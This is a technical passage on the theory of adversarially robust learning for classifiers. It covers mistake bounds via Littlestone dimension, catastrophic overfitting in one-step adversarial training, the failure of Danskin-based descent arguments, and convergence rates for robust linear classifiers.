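The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of H is the size of the largest set of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Thresholds on the real line, which label every point up to some cut +1 and every point beyond it −1, have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but with two points, no threshold labels the left one −1 and the right one +1. A class is learnable from random unperturbed examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

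The Littlestone dimension also counts points that can get either label, but each point may depend on the labels of the earlier ones. It is the depth of the largest complete binary tree, with a point at every branching and a label on every branch, in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some classifier in H. Eight thresholds have Littlestone dimension 3 because each point can halve the thresholds that remain, from eight to four to two to one. If the threshold can be any real number, the splitting never ends, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite although the VC dimension is 1.

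The Littlestone dimension, K, is also the best achievable mistake bound. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than K mistakes, because an adversary can walk down the tree and always declare the prediction wrong. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm (1987) makes at most K mistakes. It divides the classifiers still consistent with the data into two groups by the label they give the new point, then predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension K, because placing their trees under the new point would make a tree of depth K + 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining classifiers by at least one.

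Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, apply this to attacks. If some classifier in H is right on every perturbed input, then it correctly labels the whole sequence of successful attacks, and each attack in that sequence is a mistake by the learner. So at most K attacks can succeed against the Standard Optimal Algorithm, whatever the perturbation set and however the attacker chooses them.

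### CycleRobust and a perfect attack oracle

A learner cannot tell from a limit on successful attacks whether the last one has happened. For that, Montasser and colleagues assume a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and a labelled example, the oracle either returns a perturbed version that the classifier gets wrong or correctly reports that none exists. It can return any such version, not necessarily the worst. For a ReLU network, deciding whether one exists means solving the NP-complete problem from the first section.

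Their algorithm CycleRobust resembles adversarial training. It goes through the training examples in order and calls the oracle on each. If the oracle returns a misclassified perturbation, CycleRobust passes it with the correct label to an online learner, which updates the classifier. The algorithm stops after a complete pass without a successful attack. At most K passes can contain a success, and one more confirms the result, so N training examples need at most N(K + 1) oracle calls. (Montasser and colleagues write NK, which omits the confirming pass.)

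When CycleRobust stops, the classifier is robust on every training example. It is also likely to be robust on new ones. The final classifier depends only on the examples where attacks succeeded, of which there are at most K, and running CycleRobust on those alone would produce the same classifier. The other training examples therefore serve almost as a test set on which it made no error. Montasser and colleagues turn this into a bound. With probability at least 1 − β, the share of new inputs on which the classifier is not robust is at most

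$$\frac{2}{N-2K}\Big(K\ln 4+\ln\frac1\beta\Big)$$

When K = 10, training on 695 examples brings this share down to 5% with 95% confidence and needs at most 7,645 oracle calls. The guarantee holds after a finite number of rounds, extends to unseen inputs, and does not depend on convexity or a particular norm.

The number of examples grows with K, which can be much larger than the VC dimension. A second algorithm by Montasser and colleagues, RLUA (Robust Learner against Unknown Adversaries), needs a number of examples that does not depend on K. It runs CycleRobust on every small subset of the training set, uses the oracle to collect perturbations on which the resulting classifiers err in different patterns, and combines a few of the classifiers into a majority vote. It needs on the order of V·V*² examples, up to logarithmic factors, where V is the VC dimension and V* is the dual VC dimension,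 which exchanges the roles of points and classifiers. However, the number of oracle calls is exponential in V²V*² and still proportional to K. With 100 training examples and subsets of five, the first step alone takes about 75 million runs of CycleRobust.

The saving in examples is not automatic either. For linear classifiers on 3,072 input values, V and V* are both about 3,073, so V·V*² is about 29 billion. If the weights and bias are 16-bit numbers, there are at most 2⁴⁹¹⁶⁸ different classifiers. A tree of depth K requires 2ᴷ of them, so K is at most 49,168. Up to constants, CycleRobust then has the better guarantee for both examples and successful attacks.

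These results assume that H contains a perfectly robust classifier. Without that assumption, Montasser and colleagues prove that a weighted vote has at most twice the robust error of the best classifier in H, plus a small excess. If the best classifier fails on 20% of inputs, the upper bound for the vote is slightly above 40%. They can remove the factor of two, but only by running CycleRobust on every subset of the training set, and 100 examples have about 10³⁰ subsets.

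### Thresholds with a hidden perturbation set

Montasser and colleagues also prove that if a class has infinite Littlestone dimension, then for every learner with a fixed limit on the number of oracle calls, there is a perturbation set on which that learner fails. Together with CycleRobust, this shows that a class is robustly learnable from a perfect attack oracle exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite.

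Learning a robust threshold can take many successful attacks even when the learner has complete information about the unperturbed inputs, because it doesn't know how far the attacker can move them. Suppose the only unperturbed inputs are 0, with label +1, and 1, with label −1. The attacker may move the input 0 anywhere up to and including a hidden point a, and the input 1 anywhere down to a but not onto it. Only the threshold with its cut exactly at a is robust. If the learner proposes a different cut, the oracle can return a misclassified point right next to it, so the learner finds out only which side of its cut a is on. With 1,024 possible cuts, the learner may need 10 successful attacks. If a can be any real number between 0 and 1, no finite number is enough.

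A gap between the two perturbation sets limits the number of successful attacks. If the gap is at least 0.001, the learner can always place its cut midway between the highest point it has seen with label +1 and the lowest with label −1. Each successful attack at least halves that interval, which always contains the gap, so at most 9 attacks succeed. The margin γ plays the same role in the perceptron bound. Linear classifiers include thresholds, so their Littlestone dimension is also infinite without a margin.

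A learner also benefits from knowing the perturbation set. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) shows that a finite VC dimension is then sufficient for robust learning. The method repeatedly calls an ordinary learning algorithm that ignores attacks, and the number of calls grows with the squared logarithm of the number of perturbations per example. If each of 3,072 colour values can change by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are 17³⁰⁷² perturbations, whose base-2 logarithm is only about 12,600. But the method starts by listing every perturbed version of every training example, which rules it out for images.

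### A million 16-bit weights

A computer stores weights with finite precision, so every actual network belongs to a finite class. A network with one million 16-bit weights has 2¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. If one of them is robust, majority voting makes at most 16 million mistakes before it can resist every attack. That is about three times the 4.9 million attacks involved in training on 49,000 images for 100 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training set.

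However, nobody can run the algorithm, because each prediction requires the votes of up to 2^16,000,000 networks, a number with 4.8 million digits. The perfect oracle would have to attack this combined vote instead of a single network. By the formula above, a robust error of 5% on new inputs would also require about 919 million training examples.

Gradient training has no comparable mistake bound. A gradient step on a successful attack does not eliminate half of the possible networks, and it can undo the correction made after an earlier attack, as happened to the alternating classifiers in the previous section. Montasser and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that nobody had proved that adversarial training generalises to future perturbations, even to those that PGD would generate.

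For n thresholds, the lower bound is proportional to K, so CycleRobust's limit on successful attacks cannot improve by more than a constant factor there. For an arbitrary class, Montasser and colleagues prove only that the number of oracle calls grows at least with the logarithm of the logarithm of K, which leaves open whether far fewer attacks could suffice. If K were 16 million, the minimum under their formula would be just 3 calls.

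### When the attacker can miss

Practical attacks such as PGD can miss perturbations that the learner misclassifies. The limit of K successful attacks still holds, because its proof uses only the attacks that succeed. A deployed system that runs such a learner and finds out the true label after each successful attack would therefore suffer at most K of them in total, even if the attacker changes methods, though the limit does not determine when they occur.

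To produce a classifier that stays fixed after training, Montasser and colleagues attack one fresh example after another and update the classifier after each successful attack. Training ends once the same classifier survives enough attacks in a row, which is 106 when K = 10. A classifier that the attacker beats on more than 5% of inputs survives 106 attacks with probability below 0.95¹⁰⁶, or 0.44%. At most 11 classifiers can appear during training, so the chance that any such classifier passes is below 5%. Training uses at most 1,166 examples.

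The conclusion covers only future attacks by the same attack algorithm. That algorithm may respond to the final classifier and may use randomness, but it must not improve. In the extreme case, an "attacker" that returns every input unchanged satisfies the theorem, which then guarantees only high clean accuracy, and a stronger attack could still succeed on every input.

### Catastrophic overfitting

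PGD needs a gradient computation for each of its steps, so training takes much less computation with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. But a network trained with FGSM can suddenly lose its robustness to PGD while still resisting FGSM, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this collapse from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines gradually.

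Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, credits Wong, Rice and Kolter with identifying catastrophic overfitting in 2020 and tracks it in an 18-layer network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Within one epoch, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5%. In a more detailed record, PGD accuracy dropped from 44% to 11% over 100 batches while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, so that test didn't reveal the collapse either.

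A one-dimensional example shows how a single step can miss. Let the margin of the correct label be

m(δ) = 2.4·|δ − 0.4| − 0.2

with δ between −1 and 1. At δ = 0 the margin is 0.76 and falls to the right, so FGSM moves the full distance to δ = 1. There the margin is 1.24 and the loss is lower than before the attack. PGD with steps of 0.2 arrives at δ = 0.4, where the margin is −0.2 and the classifier is wrong. Training on the FGSM point would not correct this error. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, calls attack points that lower the loss abnormal adversarial examples, links them to the onset of catastrophic overfitting, and finds that suppressing them can prevent it.

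The training loss doesn't show the collapse either. Pan interpolated linearly from a running average of recent weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this path, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while the network lost 69 to 77% of its PGD accuracy.

Wong and colleagues' remedy was to start the single step from a random point in the perturbation set. Training with random starts can still collapse, as it did in the ninth epoch in Lin's experiments with a radius of 16/255. *SORA* (2026) surveys later remedies, which include larger random noise, extra penalty terms in the loss, step sizes that adapt during training, and starting points taken from earlier perturbations. The table gives the accuracies Pan reports for several of them under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. CIFAR-100 contains images like those in CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

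| Training attack and remedy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One step, no remedy | 37.3% | 16.6% |
| One step, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% |
| One step, larger noise | 47.8% | 24.9% |
| One step, penalty that aligns gradients | 48.0% | 25.4% |
| One step, start from earlier perturbations | 49.9% | 26.3% |
| One step, Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% |

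The first row is well above zero because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on separate validation images, which may predate a collapse. Weight averaging alone adds 6 points to PGD training on CIFAR-10, so the last row is the better standard for the one-step methods. The best of them match it in less time. A run of Pan's method takes about 1 hour, compared with 2 hours for PGD training.

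Pan's method penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs. As a safeguard, it also measures PGD accuracy on 1,000 validation images after every epoch and replaces the weights with their running average if accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the safeguard and none of four did with it, although Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The safeguard does not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually loses its robustness too. It also depends on PGD to detect the collapse, and in one of Pan's runs, PGD accuracy on the validation images stayed high while robustness on the test images collapsed.

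## Gradient steps on the attacks that are found

Gradient training has no useful mistake bound. The usual argument for it goes back to Mądry and colleagues and relies on John Danskin's theorem from the 1960s about the derivative of a maximum. An attack finds the worst perturbation of an example, and the gradient of the loss at that perturbation describes how the robust loss changes with the parameters. A small step against this gradient then lowers the robust loss. If this were true in every round, adversarial training would make steady progress.

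### Danskin's theorem and a false corollary

Take a single example and write g(θ, δ) for its loss at parameters θ and perturbation δ. Its worst-case loss is φ(θ), the maximum of g(θ, δ) over the perturbation set S. Danskin's theorem assumes that S is compact, as every norm ball is, that g is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that this gradient is continuous in θ and δ together. Let S*(θ) be the set of all worst perturbations at θ. Then φ changes in the direction h at the rate

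$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta)$$

This derivative is one-sided, so it describes what happens when θ starts to move along h but not along −h. If there is only one worst perturbation, φ has an ordinary gradient equal to the gradient of the loss at that perturbation, so the training step is justified.

Mądry and colleagues claimed as a corollary that minus the gradient at any worst perturbation is a descent direction for the robust loss if that gradient isn't zero, even when the worst perturbation isn't unique. Their proof sets h in Danskin's formula to this gradient. The maximum in the formula is then at least h·h, which is positive, so the robust loss rises along h. But a function that rises in one direction need not fall in the opposite one. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, gives the example of a loss θδ with δ between −1 and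 1, whose maximum is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a worst perturbation. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, yet |θ| rises whether θ moves left or right.

No direction could have reduced the robust loss there, because θ = 0 is already the minimum. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refuted the corollary with a counterexample in which a gradient step computed at an optimal attack increases the robust loss at any learning rate.

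The problem can occur with only two parameters. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and the gradients of their losses with respect to the parameters are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step against the first gradient, along (−1, −2), changes the first loss at rate −1 − 4 = −5 and the second at rate −1 + 4 = 3. The robust loss is the larger of the two, so it rises at rate 3. A step along (−1, 0) would have lowered both losses at rate 1.

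### Why training can survive this

Let the two losses be c + θ₁ + 2θ₂ and c + θ₁ − 2θ₂, so that the robust loss is c + θ₁ + 2|θ₂|. Training starts at (0, 0) with step size 0.1. A step against the first loss's gradient, (1, 2), leads to (−0.1, −0.2) and raises the robust loss to c + 0.3. Only the second perturbation is now worst, so the next step goes against its gradient, (1, −2), and leads to (−0.2, 0), where the robust loss is c − 0.2. Two steps along (−1, 0) would have reached the same point, even though the first step taken here raised the robust loss.

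This works because the robust loss in the example is convex in θ. Methods of this kind converge on convex functions even though single steps may increase the loss, and Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan's convergence results for the convex setting don't require every step to decrease it. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so these guarantees don't apply to it. Cevher remarks, however, that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

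The problem can occur without exact ties between perturbations. At θ = (0, 0.01), the first perturbation is the only worst one and its gradient is correct, but any step size above about 0.013 still raises the robust loss. Near ties may be common. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to find separate maxima of similar height that were about as far apart as random points in the ball. Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, presents a similar measurement as evidence that the worst perturbation is typically not unique. Neither measurement shows how much harm ties or near ties do, because different perturbations can have similar parameter gradients, in which case a step against one gradient lowers all the losses.

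Latorre and colleagues' corrected method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), collects many strong perturbations of each example instead of one. It then looks for the direction that minimizes the loss's largest rate of change across these perturbations. This direction is minus the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. In the example, the weighted averages are (1, s) with s between −2 and 2. The shortest is (1, 0), so DDi steps along (−1, 0). DDi still depends on the attack to find the perturbations that matter.

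Latorre and colleagues tested DDi on CIFAR-10, using networks with smooth activation functions and without batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread over the current batch. On these networks, they found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they acknowledge that current theory cannot explain this. Danskin's theorem does not strictly cover such networks, because a ReLU's gradient jumps at zero and batch normalisation makes the loss on one image depend on the perturbations of the other images in the batch.

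Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, later showed that a training method can make text classifiers look more robust than they are. They trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and attacked it by replacing words. Accuracy under one such attack was 20% after ordinary training, 27% after PGD training and 61% after DDi training. But the DDi model was almost always nearly 100% confident in its predictions. The attack looks for words whose replacement changes the model's confidence, and the DDi model's confidence barely changed. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step in DDi that normalises the gradients. They raised the ordinarily trained model's accuracy under the same attack from 20% to 59% by rescaling its outputs to be more confident, which changed none of its predictions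 on unperturbed text. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared once they recalibrated the models. This is a reason to test DDi's gains on images with attacks that do not depend on the model's confidence, though it does not show that those gains were also an illusion.

### When the attack stops short

Danskin's theorem also requires an exact maximum, which PGD may not find. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) invokes the theorem but notes that it does not strictly apply to an inexact attack, and relies instead on good empirical results.

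An inexact attack can do more damage than a tie. Suppose that in the two-gradient example the second perturbation has a slightly higher loss, but the attack always finds the first, so no later step corrects the error. Ten steps of size 0.01 lower the loss at the first perturbation by 0.5, so the training curve looks excellent throughout, but they raise the robust loss by 0.3.

The attack can also stop at a point that gives no useful gradient for training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) illustrates this with a single-ReLU network and one training point, whose input and target are both 0. The output is max(0, θx), the loss is the output squared, and the allowed inputs are between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the worst input is x = 1, with loss 1. But the slope of the loss is zero at x = 0, so a gradient attack that starts there stays there. The gradient with respect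 to θ is also zero at that point, so training doesn't change the network.

Mądry and colleagues anticipated the objection. They suggested applying the theorem to a smaller set S′ around the point the attack found, chosen so that this point is the true maximum within S′. Training then makes progress against an attacker confined to S′. This is correct if the maximum is unique, but S′ can change every round, and progress inside it does not limit the loss in the rest of the ball. They also observed that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, but this is the loss at the points the attack found, so it does not limit the loss elsewhere in the ball either.

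Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, took a more quantitative approach and measured how far an attack is from finished. Their first-order stationary condition (FOSC) for a perturbed input x′ is

$$c(x')=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}(z-x')\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta,x',y)=\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1-(x'-x)\cdot\nabla_x L$$

where x is the original input, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and the gradients on the right are those at x′. It is the amount by which the loss could still rise within the ball if its slope stayed the same everywhere. With ε = 0.1, a gradient of (3, −1) and a perturbation of (0.1, 0.05), it equals 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. The first value is already at the right edge, and moving the second from 0.05 to −0.1 would gain the remaining 0.15. The FOSC is zero when the slope is zero, or when every value that affects the loss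 is at the edge that the slope points to.

Wang and colleagues' convergence theorem makes these assumptions:

- The gradient of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most L_θθ times the distance θ moves and at most L_θx times the distance the input moves, and the gradient with respect to the input changes by at most L_xθ times the distance θ moves.
- The loss is μ-strongly concave in the input throughout the ball around every training example. This means that it curves downwards in every direction, at least as strongly as −(μ/2)‖x‖².
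- Gradients computed on random batches have a variance of at most σ².
- Every attack reaches an FOSC of at most κ.

Let L = L_θx·L_xθ/μ + L_θθ, and let Δ be the gap between the initial robust training loss and the lowest possible one. For a suitable fixed step size and T ≥ ΔL/σ² rounds, the robust training loss ρ satisfies

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\,\|\nabla\rho(\theta^t)\|_2^2\ \le\ 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\kappa}{\mu}$$

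The second term comes from the inexact attack. Under strong concavity, an input with an FOSC of κ lies within √(κ/μ) of the true worst one, so the parameter gradient is off by at most L_θx√(κ/μ). More rounds do not remove this error. If σ, Δ and the three smoothness constants are all 1 and μ = 0.1, then L = 11, and 17,600 rounds bring the first term down to 0.1. With κ = 0.01, the second term remains 0.2.

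Even with a perfect attack, the theorem bounds the gradient of the robust loss, not the loss. The gradient can be small at a poor local minimum, at a saddle point or on a plateau. For example, a one-hidden-layer ReLU network whose weights are all zero gives ten classes equal probability for every input. On a training set with equally many images of each class, the gradient that training computes is zero, but the robust loss is 2.30 and the network is no better than guessing. Training can end up somewhere similar in practice. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned to predict the same class for every image, although the same networks could learn an accurate classifier from unperturbed images. The bound also applies to an average over rounds, so it does not support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the algorithm can find a robust model in the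 last round.

Strong concavity is the least realistic assumption. It makes the worst perturbation unique, which removes Latorre and colleagues' objection but contradicts the many separate maxima that Mądry and colleagues found. It also can never hold for ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss. The outputs of such a network are linear in the input on any region where no unit switches on or off, and cross-entropy is convex in the outputs. The loss is therefore convex in the input on each region, so it cannot be strongly concave on a ball that contains part of one.

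The experiments in the same work also depart from the theorem. The bound is best when every attack is as accurate as possible, but Wang and colleagues got better final robustness by using weak attacks early in training and strong ones later. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a wide network trained this way had 48.7% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported. Under a different attack the gain was smaller, from 46.8% to 47.3%, and clean accuracy was lower, at 85.0% instead of 87.3%.

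### A penalty that makes the inner problem easy

Strong concavity can hold if the attacker pays for distance instead of facing a hard limit. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi proposed this in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, and Wang and colleagues later modelled their proof on it. The worst-case loss of an example becomes

$$\varphi_\lambda(\theta;x,y)=\max_{x'}\big[L(\theta,x',y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2\big]$$

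Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most K times the distance the input moves. The penalty has curvature −2λ, so if λ > K/2, the expression in brackets is strongly concave, with μ = 2λ − K. It then has a unique maximum, which gradient ascent finds reliably. Training by gradient steps has the same kind of guarantee as before, a mean squared gradient of order 1/√T plus a floor from the attack's remaining error, but the concavity now comes from the penalty. The network needs smooth activation functions, because K is infinite for a ReLU network.

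The penalised loss also gives a certificate. By its definition,

$$L(\theta,x',y)\le\varphi_\lambda(\theta;x,y)+\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2\quad\text{for every }x'$$

For instance, suppose the loss at a shift δ is 0.5 + 0.4δ + δ². This is convex, with K = 2, so the plain inner problem is not concave. With λ = 2, the penalised loss is 0.5 + 0.4δ − δ², which peaks at 0.54 when δ = 0.2. The loss at any shift is therefore at most 0.54 + 2δ². This bound is exact at δ = 0.2, where both sides are 0.62, but at δ = 1 it is 2.54 while the true loss is 1.9.

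Averaging the inequality over the data gives the result that Sinha and colleagues emphasise. If an attacker moves the inputs by an average squared distance of at most r, the average loss after the attack is at most λr plus the average of φ_λ. For a model trained on n examples, they add a term of order 1/√n to account for the difference between the sample and the distribution. In this setting, called distributional robustness, the attacker has one budget for the whole distribution and can divide it unevenly among inputs. With r = 0.01, the attacker may move every input by 0.1, or only 1% of the inputs by 1. If λ = 10 and the average of φ_λ is 0.2, the average loss is at most 0.3, apart from the sampling term, but the result does not identify which inputs remain correctly classified.

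The inequality for single inputs can do that at short range. An image is correctly classified wherever its cross-entropy is below ln 2. If its φ_λ is 0.2 and λ = 10, the inequality guarantees this within a Euclidean distance of 0.22. This radius is far too small to cover the usual ℓ∞ ball, whose corners are 1.74 away. At the corners, the penalty term alone would be 30, whereas guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30. A smaller λ would tighten the bound, but below K/2 the inner problem may not be concave, so gradient ascent may miss its maximum.

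### Hardness of the general problem

Without a penalty or some other special structure, even a local solution can be hard to compute. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) studied smooth functions that need not be convex for the minimising player or concave for the maximising one. They proved that finding a point where neither player can gain more than a small amount by a short move is PPAD-complete, in a range of accuracies where such a point always exists. PPAD-complete problems, which include finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, always have a solution, but no efficient method for them is known. They also proved unconditionally that any method using only the function's values and gradients needs a number of queries that grows exponentially in at least one of the dimension, the inverse of the error and the function's two smoothness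 constants. By contrast, when there is no opponent, gradient descent finds an approximately stationary point of a smooth function in a polynomial number of steps.

Under the constraints in their construction, one player's position limits the other's moves. In adversarial training, however, the perturbation set does not depend on the parameters. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2025) covers this case by proving PPAD-hardness when each player has a separate set of allowed moves, and in particular when the joint domain is a hypercube.

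These theorems concern the hardest functions in a broad class, and a network's loss on real images may be easier. But they rule out a general theorem that gradient methods efficiently reach a local solution whenever the loss is smooth. A local solution would also not be enough for robustness, because it only prevents the attacker from gaining by a small change to the perturbation. In the toy network of the first section, the worst perturbation was at the opposite edge of the ball.

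### Attacking the wrong quantity

So far the attacker has tried to raise the same loss that the classifier tries to lower. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) object to this in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. The aim is to reduce classification error, and cross-entropy is a surrogate for it. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, up to a constant factor, so it makes sense for the classifier to minimise it. But an attacker who maximises an upper bound may not raise the error at all.

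Cevher's lecture illustrates the difference with an image of a dog and four possible labels. Under one perturbation, the classifier gives dog a probability of 0.49 and cat 0.51, so it is wrong, with a cross-entropy of 0.71. Under another, it gives dog 0.26 and the other three labels 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, so it is still right, but the cross-entropy is 1.35. An attack that maximises cross-entropy perfectly would choose the second perturbation and miss the one that causes an error. This cannot happen with only two labels, because the cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin falls.

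The objection matters when the robust loss is not low, as is the case for most networks trained on CIFAR-10, because the usual attack can then select the wrong points for training the classifier. It does not affect the inference that few examples are vulnerable when the loss is low.

Robey and colleagues' remedy is the best targeted attack (BETA). For each wrong label, the attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises that label's score minus the correct label's score, and keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. If any perturbation in the ball causes an error, an exact search finds one. The classifier still takes a gradient step on the cross-entropy at the chosen point. Because the two players now have different objectives, Robey and colleagues call the game non-zero-sum.

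This change has a theoretical drawback. The chosen perturbation changes with the parameters, and in the original problem Danskin's theorem lets training ignore that change when computing the gradient, if the maximum is unique. The theorem does not cover an attacker who maximises something other than the training loss. The search over perturbations also remains non-concave for a network, so BETA can miss errors just as PGD can.

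Cevher's lecture compares the two training methods on CIFAR-10, with ten attack steps each. It reports accuracy under five attacks at the best and last epochs. Since accuracy under any one attack is an upper estimate of true robust accuracy, the table below keeps only the lowest of the five.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy, best epoch | Lowest accuracy under attack, best epoch | Clean accuracy, last epoch | Lowest accuracy under attack, last epoch |
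|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.7% | 43.6% | 83.2% | 39.5% |
| BETA | 85.4% | 44.3% | 85.3% | 44.1% |

At the best epoch, BETA gains less than a point of robust accuracy. Its main advantage is that it avoids robust overfitting, the decline late in PGD training that lowers robust accuracy by about 4 points. Stopping PGD training at the right epoch would recover most of that difference and take less compute, since BETA needs nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10, one for each wrong label.

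## Rates of convergence for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, adversarial training avoids the two main difficulties of the previous section, because a formula gives the worst perturbation exactly and the robust loss is convex in the weights. This makes it possible to work out how fast training succeeds, which depends strongly on the norm and the number of input values.

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and write c for the radius of the ℓ∞ ball. Since the attacker can lower the margin by c times ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, the worst margin on an example is

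$$m(w)=y\,w\cdot x-c\,\|w\|_1$$

With two labels, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, and the robust loss over N training examples, here a sum instead of an average, is

$$L(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\big(1+e^{-m_i(w)}\big)$$

It is convex because −m_i is a linear function plus a norm, and ln(1 + eᶻ) is convex and increasing in z.

The robust maximum margin γ is the largest value that the smallest m_i can take when w has Euclidean length 1, and u is the direction that achieves it. For a single example with label +1, moving each input value towards zero by c, stopping at zero, gives a vector with direction u and length γ. With c = 0.5, the input (1, 0.2) from the earlier sections becomes (0.5, 0), so u = (1, 0) and γ = 0.5.

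If γ is positive, the data are robustly separable and the loss has no minimum. Doubling w doubles every margin, so the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, and training can converge only in the direction of w. If the radius is too large for any classifier to resist every attack, the loss has a minimum at finite weights. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) show in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that, for the closely related exponential loss, these weights are also the solution of ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights.

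### Fast rates for the ℓ2 ball

With an ℓ2 ball, the attacker subtracts c‖w‖₂ from the margin instead of c‖w‖₁. This amount is the same for all weight vectors of length 1, so the best direction is the one that ordinary training also approaches, but adversarial training approaches it faster. Let γ₂ be the largest margin on the unperturbed data. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove that the robust loss falls at a rate of ln²t/t after t rounds, and that the classifier resists all attacks of radius c after a number of rounds polynomial in 1/(γ₂ − c). Ordinary gradient descent can need a number exponential in 1/(γ₂ − c).

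The gradient steps are essential to this result. Charles and colleagues consider a learner that instead stores every attack and picks any linear classifier that fits the data and all the stored attacks. In the worst case, its margin can stay small for a number of rounds exponential in the input dimension, even with only two training examples. Each attack rules out only poor classifiers that point in nearly the same direction as the current one, and a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are far apart.

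In Li and colleagues' analysis, the error in the direction of the weights after T rounds of adversarial training is of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ln T for ordinary training. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the errors after a million rounds are 0.001 and 0.07. The faster rate requires choosing the radius to suit the number of rounds.

### Any constant step size for the ℓ∞ ball

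The ℓ∞ penalty c‖w‖₁ does change the best direction, because it favours classifiers that put their weight on few inputs. Li and colleagues proved that training approaches this direction too, but their proof needs a step size that shrinks exponentially in √d, where d is the number of inputs. For d = 3,072, the step size would be about 10⁻²⁴ if the constant in the exponent were 1.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, removed this restriction. For any constant step size η and any robustly separable dataset, they prove that

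$$\Big\|\frac{w_t}{\|w_t\|_2}-u\Big\|_2\le C\,\frac{\ln\ln t}{\ln t}$$

for large t, where C depends on the dataset and on η. The robust loss falls as 1/t, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that also depends on the dataset.

The logarithm in the denominator comes from the logistic loss. Each gradient step multiplies an example's contribution by λ = 1/(1 + eᵐ), the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label under attack. As the margins grow, λ shrinks and the steps become tiny. Let v be the component of w along u. As in the perceptron proof, each update increases v by at least ηγ times the sum of the λ's. At least one example has a worst margin of at most γv, so its λ is at least ½e^(−γv). It follows that e^(γv) grows by at least ηγ²/2 per round, and therefore

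$$v_t\ge\frac1\gamma\ln\Big(1+\frac{\eta\gamma^2t}{2}\Big)$$

A longer argument shows that the part of w perpendicular to u grows no faster than ln ln t. The ratio of this part to the part parallel to u gives the rate of convergence.

An example with two inputs shows that the rate cannot be improved. Let the inputs be (½, ¼) and (½, ½), both with label +1, and let c = ¼. Against positive weights, the attacker turns them into (¼, 0) and (¼, ¼). The best direction is (1, 0), because the second weight has no effect on the first example after the attack. But training on the second example keeps increasing the second weight, by ever smaller steps. The first weight grows like 4 ln t and the second like 4 ln ln t, so the error in direction approaches ln ln t / ln t. This ratio is 0.19 at t = 10⁶ and 0.12 at t = 10¹², and it does not reach 0.01 until t is about 10²⁸¹.

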